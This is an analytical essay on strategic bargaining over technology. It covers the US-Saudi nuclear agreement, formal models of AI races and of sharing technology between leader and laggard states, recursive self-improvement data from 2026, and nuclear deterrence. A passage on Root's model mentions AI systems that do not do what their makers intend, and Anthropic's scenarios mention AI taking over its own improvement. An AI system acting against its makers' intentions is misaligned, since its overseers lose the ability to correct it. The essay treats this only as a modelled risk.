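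The first study would consider enrichment of up to 5 per cent on Saudi soil, and a separate one would consider fuel of just under 20 per cent for some advanced reactors, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). The foundation wants Congress to oppose the agreement. The two limits offer less protection than they seem to, because reaching them takes about 71 and 90 per cent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. President Trump has said that there will be no enrichment, although the agreement's text describes a possible path to it.

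The Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said Saudi Arabia does not want a nuclear weapon but would build one if Iran did. Like India before 1964, Saudi Arabia could therefore acquire civilian nuclear technology before a rival's bomb gives it a strong reason to build weapons. But it has no power reactor yet, and it has already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb.

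The Additional Protocol lets inspectors look for secret activity at places a government has not declared. The special arrangement would provide extra information and quicker access, but apparently only at the sites it covers. *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that the arrangement is therefore not an adequate substitute for the protocol. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) points out that only two current American nuclear partners, Argentina and Brazil, lack the protocol, and that they have their own regional inspection system.

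Supporters of the agreement say that Saudi Arabia might otherwise turn to China or Russia, which usually ask for fewer assurances. This is a serious argument for selling reactors, because a supplier of reactors and fuel keeps some influence over the buyer. It is a weaker argument for enrichment. Menton notes that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology. A Saudi enrichment plant would also reduce the kingdom's need for imported fuel, which a supplier could withhold.

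The United States could try to keep control by building and operating the plant itself, without letting Saudi staff access the technology. Davenport doubts that the United States could prevent all leakage or secure the plant in a conflict. If Saudi Arabia took control of the plant, recovering it would be much harder than cancelling a fuel shipment, even if Saudi staff had learned little about building another one.

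The Saudi agreement could also weaken the conditions in other countries' agreements, even if the kingdom never enriches any uranium, because those countries can use its terms in their own negotiations. The UAE's agreement lets it seek a revision if a neighbour obtains more generous terms from the United States. The United States has already opened the way to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and Kroenig's findings suggest that these technologies deserve more caution than reactors.

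In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026), AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, expected the agreement to come into force later that month but said the incoming Democratic Congress could still obstruct it. Trump says cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognising Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

Even if the study is negative, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to pursue enrichment alone or with another country, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Davenport. If the report is correct, the American restriction on Saudi enrichment could end with about two-thirds of the agreement still to run.

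## Could an agreement to share technology stop a race to advanced AI?

In a formal model by Stafford and Trager, an agreement to share technology could stop the race if the laggard (the party that is behind) is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. The leader hands over its older discoveries for as long as the laggard does no research of its own, and the race resumes if either side breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain of this kind. Their paper is a 2022 draft marked preliminary, and several of its results come from numerical calculations, not proofs.

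### The terms of the exchange

Two states accumulate units of basic AI knowledge. At some level that neither knows in advance, a state discovers "transformative AI" (TAI), which stands for any breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. With probability φ it also causes an accident, which costs both states λ.
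3. A discovery that goes beyond everything known so far turns out to be TAI with probability θ. Neither state has any further moves after that.
4. If nobody has reached TAI, the state that knows more can give the other as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

The leader gets α in every period from each unit of knowledge that only it has. Once both states have the unit, each gets α/2 from it per period. The first state to reach TAI gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Copied knowledge causes no accidents, because the leader has already tried it out.

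Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of technology, which keeps the gap between them constant, but it does not share when it reaches TAI. A "grim trigger" enforces the deal. If the leader fails to share even once, or the laggard does any research, the two never cooperate again. The leader is certain to reach TAI first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

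### Neither too close nor too far behind

One might expect a deal to be easiest when the laggard has almost no chance of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and find that it depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. Their main worked case has δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, τ = 1, κ = 4 and an expected accident cost of 0.25 per period for each state that does research. Solving the model with these values and different levels of α gives three outcomes when the gap is very large:

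| Yield of a discovery per period (α) | What happens when the laggard is very far behind |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | The laggard gives up research even though the leader shares nothing |
| About 0.33 to 0.5 | The laggard would do research, so the leader shares in order to avoid the accidents |
| Above 0.5 | The leader refuses to share and both states race |

In the first two rows, a large enough gap prevents a race. Stafford and Trager's worked case has α = 0.9, so it falls in the third row. A shared discovery yields each state 0.45 per period, which is worth 8.55 today. A laggard with no hope of reaching TAI can still expect 0.4 discoveries per period, worth 3.42, while its research and accident costs are only 1.25. It will therefore never drop out, and the leader has little reason to compensate it for doing so.

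A deal is still possible at a middling gap, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. They report that both states cooperate at a gap of 2, that the laggard defects at a gap of 1, and that the leader defects at 3 or more. Solving the model with their parameters shows by how much, measured in periods' worth of research costs:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the agreement, compared with racing | Leader's gain from sharing, compared with refusing |
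|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 per cent | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24 per cent | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17 per cent | 5.8 | −0.5 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up. The leader decides whether to share just after making a discovery, so if it refuses, the race starts with a gap one unit wider. The leader loses 8.55 by sharing. At a gap of 2, avoiding the race is worth 9.3 to the leader, so it shares. At a gap of 3, the leader would very probably win the race, so avoiding it is worth only 8.1 and the leader refuses to share.

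### Why higher stakes can help

Stafford and Trager then lower the cost of losing, κ, from 4 to 1, and there is no longer any gap at which both sides would accept the deal. The laggard is more willing than before and would accept even at a gap of 1. The leader refuses because it now minds losing less and has no strong reason to keep the laggard out of the race. At a gap of 1, avoiding a race is worth only 7.4 to the leader, less than the 8.55 it gives up by sharing.

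But higher stakes also give a close laggard more reason to race. The model allows a deal only at a gap of 1 if κ is 2, a gap of 2 if κ is 4, and a gap of 3 if κ is 8. Two states at a gap of 2 could therefore lose their agreement if they came to think that TAI mattered either less or more. Since nobody can measure these stakes, and estimates of them change with each new AI model, the narrow range is a serious weakness in practice. The range depends on the chosen parameters, though, and Stafford and Trager mention other values at which several gaps work.

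### Why payments can unravel

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race and keep its discoveries to itself. Schwarz and Sonin's stream of payments can preserve peace because the receiver can still attack if the money stops. In a technology race, a laggard that does no research and receives no technology falls further behind every time the leader makes a discovery. As the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, the leader has less reason to keep paying.

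Suppose that the laggard would give up for good once it was five discoveries behind, and that it is now four behind. The leader will stop paying the laggard after the leader's next discovery, because the laggard will then give up anyway. If the leader makes a discovery in 80 per cent of periods, the laggard can expect payments for little more than one period, so it does better to resume research while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee this and will not pay at a gap of four. Three is then the largest gap at which it might pay, but the same reasoning rules out payment there and at every smaller gap.

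If discoveries came in only 5 per cent of periods, payments at a gap of 4 would last 20 periods on average, which might be enough to keep the laggard out of the race. Stafford and Trager find cases in which only payment works, only sharing works, or both do. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably a long way off. Fast progress does not widen the gap under a sharing agreement, so the leader still has reason to fear that the laggard will resume the race.

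In Fearon's model the receiver's leverage leads to further demands, but here it makes the leader keep its promise. The two results are compatible because the laggard receives only enough to match the leader's latest discovery. If the gap were 2, one extra unit from the leader or a single stolen discovery would reduce it to 1, and the laggard would then prefer to race.

In the sharing model, the laggard also cannot ask for better terms. The leader chooses how much to transfer, and the agreement fixes this at one unit per discovery. A real laggard could threaten to resume research unless the leader shared faster, which would bring back Fearon's problem of repeated demands.

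### Secret research and concealed discoveries

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two ways, and in both cases one state cannot monitor the other at all.

In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would reveal the research and end the agreement. Because the laggard still receives the leader's older discoveries if its secret research fails, cheating is sometimes worthwhile, and the leader then never agrees to share. In other cases the laggard keeps its promise even though the leader can't observe whether it does research, because TAI is too distant, or accidents are too likely or harmful, to justify cheating.

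*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement whose breach restarts a race. It suggests judging such agreements by how much the first defector's chance of winning rises. In its worked example, the laggard starts two discoveries behind the leader. If it secretly made one discovery while the leader made none, its chance of winning would rise from 24 to 35 per cent. If the leader noticed only after a second discovery, the two would be level.

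In the second extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the two agree on a timetable. The leader must transfer one unit every K periods, whether or not it has discovered anything. With ν = 0.4 and a transfer every three periods, the leader discovers nothing in 22 per cent of intervals and must give up part of its lead. If it started two units ahead and had three such intervals in a row, it would have nothing left to transfer. The laggard could not tell whether the leader had been unlucky or was breaking the agreement, and the deal would collapse. Stafford and Trager still find parameter values at which a timetable works, as long as TAI is unlikely to come from any one discovery.

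They expect less trouble in practice because a laggard would have to hire staff and acquire resources to cheat on a large scale, and others would probably notice. They accept that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary.

### One ladder of knowledge

The model places all knowledge on a single ladder, so each state can count the rungs between them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects to treating knowledge as an amount. It describes knowledge as evidence plus a framework for interpreting it, and says a developer cannot simply hand knowledge over. Two AI laboratories may also take different approaches, so that each is ahead in some areas. An old discovery could then be worth much more or much less than one rung to the laggard.

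Stafford and Trager do not try to measure a unit, but they suggest that the leader could disclose all of its research up to a set date, or disclose specific milestones on a schedule. A rule based on dates is easier to check, but it would not keep constant the gap that matters for a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes a follower's calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from its catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still remain ahead. If the leader needed a year to make its last advances and the follower could repeat them in four months, a rule that kept the calendar lag at a year would leave the leader with only a four-month margin.

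A sharing agreement can also shift military power toward the laggard, even if the gap in knowledge stays constant. Under the earlier assumption that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the combined strength, a leader with 6 units has a 60 per cent chance against a laggard with 4. If the leader makes ten discoveries and matches each with a transfer, the totals become 16 and 14, and the leader's chance falls to 53 per cent. If it had shared nothing and the laggard had made no progress, the leader's chance would have risen to 80 per cent.

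The assumption that copied technology causes no accidents matters too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states deploy technologies before they have learned to limit the risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In those conditions, an agreement that preserved the gap between them would be safer than one that closed it.

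### If the laggard can attack

Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to future work. In their model, the laggard knows that it will lose and can only choose how to wait. This omission matters more than the others because the agreement leads to the kind of sudden, large shift in power over which fully informed states may fight.

Suppose the laggard could launch an attack that permanently ended AI research on both sides but left both with the knowledge they already had. The attack would lower the laggard's own payoff by 10. In the worked case, with a gap of 2, the future transfers are worth about 35 to the laggard. The prospect of losing lowers its payoff by nearly as much, and the leader's accidents lower it by about 3. The table shows the laggard's total payoff from each course, and what happens if the chance that a new discovery is TAI doubles.

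| Laggard's choice | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | −2.4 | −28.5 |
| Resume the race | −4.7 | −24.4 |
| Attack | −10 | −10 |

In the first case the laggard keeps the agreement, and the option of war changes nothing. In the second it attacks. The model keeps θ fixed, so the states never come to believe that TAI is near. Real governments would watch for signs that it is, and a laggard that had waited for years might attack once it saw them. The leader might also choose to attack, since it would have no need to share if it could wreck the laggard's laboratories with little loss to itself.

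A promise by the leader not to exploit its victory would help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible after gaining a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its terms on every rival. It concludes that this would be very hard if adversaries were confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and use it against them, but that the prospects would be better if they were uncertain.

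In the sharing model, such a promise has a different effect from lowering κ to 1 for both states, which destroys the agreement because the leader stops fearing defeat. The promise lowers κ for the laggard alone, and the agreement then works at gaps of 1 and 2. But the leader must keep its promise after TAI, when the laggard can no longer punish the leader for breaking it.

Some writers assume that losing would be so bad that no agreement to share technology is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which whoever controls artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most human mental work) completely dominates the other side. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage a nuclear war would do. In the AGI race, neither side fears retaliation and waiting does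 not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the threshold for going ahead stays the same however bad the catastrophe would be. This result holds only if the loser cannot act before the winner finishes. If the state that is behind could strike in time, that would restore some deterrence but risk a war.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the decision whether to develop superintelligence as a problem of trust. It argues that a state would hold back if it were confident that its rival would too, but that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, the laggard faces a loss that enough useful technology can offset.

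### Other models of the race

Sharing information about capabilities is different from sharing the capabilities themselves. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between states that divide their effort between performance and safety. It compares races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or public. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggested that public information could be more dangerous, because rivals who learn that their capabilities are close put less effort into safety.

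That finding depends on how decisive the race is. If a small lead raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 99 per cent, close rivals have a strong reason to neglect safety, but if it raises the chance only to 55 per cent, their reason is much weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the added danger when rivals discover that they are close.

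An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that the model covers accidents but not preventive attacks. Adding attacks could reverse the benefit of openness. The draft cites Bas and Coe's finding that the estimated time until a state finishes arming predicts preventive war better than whether it is arming at all. Public information that a leader was almost finished could therefore start a war even if it calmed the race.

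RAND, an American research institute, has published two models of a race between states. In the first, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two identical countries each choose a normal or accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

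With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, that gain is 16 before subtracting the cost, c. If c is 10, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. If c is 25, neither gains by accelerating alone, so both can keep to the normal pace if each trusts the other to do so.

Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation even when c is 10. If one breach leads both countries to accelerate permanently, and any profits made before AGI arrives are ignored, a country that breaks the agreement gains from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round. With these numbers, the threat of permanent acceleration is enough to deter a breach as long as the chance of AGI arriving in that round is below 62.5 per cent. In this model too, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the decisive technology gets closer.

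The countries in this model share no technology and cannot attack. Mutual restraint reduces the danger but still leaves one country in second place, with a payoff of 20. If that country could get 30 by fighting, it would fight even though both had kept to the agreed pace. Abraham and colleagues note, however, that a country may gain more by coming second than they assume, which would make fighting less attractive.

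In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the frontier technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing is not stable, but "pacing" is, in which a leader too far ahead of safety research pauses until the research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

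Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 4 per cent a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Pacing development to match safety gives up half of that growth, so it is better for the two firms together only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 2 per cent a year. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

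The leader in this model shares no technology, but it may let its rival catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a leading state that paused would be a declining state in the sense used earlier, and might prefer to attack while it was still ahead.

| Model | What the parties share | If states could also attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Older discoveries | The agreement lasts only while the laggard loses less by waiting than by fighting |
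| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Information about capabilities | Openness could prompt an attack on a state that is almost finished |
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing | Restraint still leaves a loser with a possible motive for war |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing, though the laggard can catch up | A leader might fight to keep its lead |

RAND's second model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), does include attacks. In its simplest version, the United States and China each make a single choice. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs makes the rivalry worse each time. Abraham and colleagues find the opposite for repeated play, because countries in their model can sustain restraint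 by threatening future punishment.

Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, or AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. In Stafford and Trager's model, the danger of accidents can similarly lead even a very secure leader to share. A shared danger makes an attack less attractive only if the attack would not remove it. A state that believed it could end the danger by destroying its rival's laboratories would have one more reason to strike.

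## Could AI self-improvement turn a small concession into a decisive advantage?

It could, if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a lead of a few months grew into a very large one. The evidence from 2026 does not show such growth, but does not rule it out. Even a very large lead in AI might not let a state impose its terms on a rival with nuclear weapons.

The question is whether AI creates a jump in the success function, or a stretch so steep that transferring a little knowledge greatly changes the odds of winning. Fully informed states may fight if there is a jump, as they do over the river crossing. If there is a steep stretch, they can still settle, but only by trading very small amounts of knowledge at a time, and they may be unable to measure AI knowledge precisely enough to do that.

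### How growth changes the value of a lag

If a laggard follows the leader's path exactly four months behind, the ratio between them always equals the factor by which the leader has grown over the last four months. The table calculates this ratio for three growth laws, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

Under steady growth, capability doubles every four months. Under explosive growth, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the leader's current month and T is 24. Under slowing growth, capability starts at 12 units and rises by one unit a month, so its percentage growth falls each month.

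| Leader's capability as a multiple of the laggard's | Steady | Explosive | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Month 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.14 |
| Month 23 | 2 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Month 23, after a gift that cuts the lag to one month | 1.19 | 2 | 1.03 |

Under slowing growth the ratio falls towards 1, so the leader has less and less to lose by sharing. Under explosive growth the same gift becomes more valuable every month. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of combined capability, a gift of three months' progress lowers the leader's chance from 54 to 51 per cent at month 0, and from 83 to 67 per cent at month 23.

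Explosive growth also makes the contest more offence-dominant in Fearon's sense. At month 0, a state one month behind has a 49 per cent chance of winning, and a state one month ahead has a 51 per cent chance. At month 23 the figures are 33 and 67 per cent, and three days before the end they are 8 and 92 per cent, which is close to a jump. A state could still divide its concessions into small steps, because at month 23 cutting a four-month lag by one day changes the chance of winning by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

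Whether the laggard attacks also depends on how often the states can renegotiate. Between month 20 and month 24, its chance of winning falls from 33 per cent to almost nothing. If both states are very patient and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, Powell's threshold for preventive war is a drop of 25 points between agreements. A laggard that had to wait those four months for the next agreement would therefore attack. With monthly agreements, no single drop would exceed 17 points, which is below the threshold.

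### Whether growth could be explosive

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Many models of it use equations in which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a fixed date, as the 1/(T − t) curve does at month 24. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than these models suggest. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, but the curve could still describe a long period of growth before some limit stopped it.

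A developer has to design and train a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he objects that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

In a toy model Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, computing speed first doubles in two years. Digital researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the time each one takes shrinks toward zero. If every doubling took at least a month, only a limited number would fit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring doubling times arbitrarily close to zero.

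Even if the growth curve has no vertical asymptote, a small lag can become a huge gap. Suppose capability squares with each generation, from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. A developer one generation behind trails by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16. Ord himself warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

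AI is also a lumpy good because it advances in generations. A laggard that obtains the weights of a model one generation newer than its own gains all of that generation's improvement at once.

### What researchers measured in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as one that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and Winter's coauthors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper concludes that an explosion is possible, but that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start one.

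Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work, so the second figure especially needs outside confirmation.

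OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending indicates how heavily researchers use these tools, but not how much the tools speed up research.

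Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If coding took half of a project's time and became ten times faster, the project would go only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half would take as long as before.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

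- the return to research, meaning how much better algorithms get when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Progress accelerates if the product is above 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1. The last case can still look like steady growth because companies keep adding staff and chips.

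The researchers put the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9 per cent a point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain.

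The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own estimates. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent a point. But the threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. With those values, the threshold would be between 8 and 13 per cent a point, a range that includes 9 per cent.

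Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In their paper, they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current gain.

Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress. If capability had been doubling every four months, a four-month lag at that pace would cover about ten doublings, and the leader would be roughly 1,000 times as capable as the laggard instead of twice as capable. Each condition in this calculation is in doubt.

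Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a similar range of futures. As The Decoder summarises, progress might stall, efficiency gains might continue while people still set the direction, or AI might take over its own improvement entirely. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it has not seen progress level off so far, and it places itself in the second scenario. Anthropic builds these systems and so has an interest in that forecast, but Chan and colleagues also expect much more automation within a few years.

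### Spurts that fade

An acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using one unit of computing power, and AI cuts one of them to a tenth of a unit. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1, but further improvements to the same process cannot bring it below 1.

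During the spurt, a leader could train about 1.8 times as many models as a laggard with the same chips. The gap would close once the laggard made the same improvements. A government that mistook the spurt for the start of explosive growth would overestimate the value of its lead and the danger of sharing anything.

### What weights or methods are worth to the receiver

The fixed lag in the table assumes that the laggard has everything it needs to retrace the leader's path. A laggard short of chips may gain much less from a gift. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple formulas for capability. Suppose the leader has algorithms of quality 8 and 8 units of training compute (the computing power used to build a model), and the laggard has algorithms of quality 2 and 2 units of compute.

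| | Leader | Laggard before the gift | Laggard after receiving the leader's algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability = algorithms × compute | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Algorithms help only up to the level of compute | 64 | 4 | 4 |

The second row is a deliberately extreme case, in which the better algorithms are useless to the laggard until it has more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues regard it as well established that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones, so the truth probably lies between the two rows. A leader can share methods more safely if it expects its rival to remain short of chips than if the rival is about to catch up in chips.

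Weights are different because the leader has already paid for the training. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. A receiver with 1 per cent as many chips could then run the equivalent of tens of thousands, compared with the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ now.

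Those artificial researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much this would hold them back. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone cannot cause an explosion, and stolen or donated weights would give a state with few chips only a one-time gain. If small experiments are enough, the same weights could let that state keep improving its AI on its own.

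The timing of a gift also matters, because a large training run can take three months or more. In the explosive example, a laggard that received new methods at month 21 would not finish training a model with them until month 24. It could start using a trained model's weights much sooner. Late in an acceleration, stolen weights would therefore threaten the leader more than leaked research papers, unless the laggard could use the papers to improve a model it already had.

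A shortage of data would limit a receiver more in some fields than in others. AI systems can test their own answers in mathematics, coding and AI research, and learn from the results. Progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments, so a receiver could catch up in software but remain well behind in laboratory work.

A shortage of skilled staff may matter less, because a model that can do the research supplies some of the missing labour. That would weaken the protection that tacit knowledge gave the owners of earlier technologies.

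Sharing could even change the growth law. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers and finds that sharing improvements can make their research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single developer's research is. Two states that each expected slowing growth could then accelerate it by pooling their discoveries. A calculation that counts only the change in the lag would miss this effect.

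### A lead in AI and a decisive advantage

The ratio of two states' AI capabilities can differ greatly from the ratio of their military strength. A state might be 1,000 times better than its rival at optimising algorithms but only slightly better at finding submarines. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and they think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term.

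They also warn that small differences in technical skill between AI developers could lead to large differences in power. Chan and colleagues think that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to strike first. They add that a balance could survive if AI spreads to other states, and that gains in areas where defence has the advantage might even improve stability.

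In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon argues against the idea that AI would give one state a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. In his view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

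The leader could escape this vulnerability only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or with an almost perfect defence. A first strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stocks at nearly the same moment. A defence would have to stop smuggled bombs as well as missiles. The rival could respond to new threats by using decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or hiding weapons in advance.

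The value of attacking depends heavily on how reliably the attack destroys the rival's weapons. Suppose that the rival has 100 nuclear weapons and that the leader has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 9.5 per cent. Suppose also that the prize is worth 100, the leader already has half of it, victory is 90 per cent likely, and the leader would lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated. Attacking is then worth about −5, far less than the 50 the leader already has.

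If the attacker's reliability rose to 99.99 per cent, the chance of a surviving weapon would fall to 1 per cent, and attacking would be worth about 80. A tiny technical improvement would turn a satisfied state into a dissatisfied one. If AI makes the value of war between nuclear powers rise steeply at some point, that point is probably where a disarming strike becomes reliable.

Fearon argues that no leader could know that the strike had become that reliable. Its success would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance, so even a very capable AI could not give a trustworthy estimate. The rival could also use decoys to make the strike less reliable again. This is a strong reason to expect that a cautious government would not attack deliberately, but a weaker one if the government trusts its AI's forecast too much.

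Fearon expects AI ideas to reach the battlefield slowly, because building factories and training forces takes time. But a defender also needs time to build launchers and submarines, so faster AI progress could favour the attacker for a while if the attack were mainly digital and the remedy mainly physical. Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications could greatly strengthen conventional operations in the short run, but says he does not know whether this is realistic.

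His argument applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, and mainly to their vital interests. AI could still help the leading state defeat a non-nuclear state or take marginal territory from a nuclear one. Fearon compares a serious dispute between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The state with the lead in AI would not automatically win, because the other state may care more about the issue and bid higher. States could therefore still bargain over concessions that do not threaten their survival, and an AI lead could provide some leverage.

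### When a government acts on a forecast

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it, even if Fearon is correct and the advantage would never have come. Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

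The growth laws in the table show why such a belief could be hard to correct. At month 20, under both steady and explosive growth, the leader has twice the laggard's capability and has doubled its own over the previous four months. The laggard would need a longer record to tell the two laws apart, and the leader might be hiding part of that record.

Under steady growth, the laggard's chance of winning would stay at 33 per cent. Under explosive growth, it would be close to zero after four months. With a threshold of 25 points, the laggard would attack if it thought explosive growth was at least 75 per cent likely. If war would destroy only a tenth of what was at stake, the threshold would be 11 points, and the laggard would attack if it thought explosive growth was at least about 33 per cent likely.

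The contributors disagree about what makes this danger worse. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest risk is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In the example above, openness would reassure a laggard that feared explosive growth only if that fear was wrong, and would otherwise confirm it.

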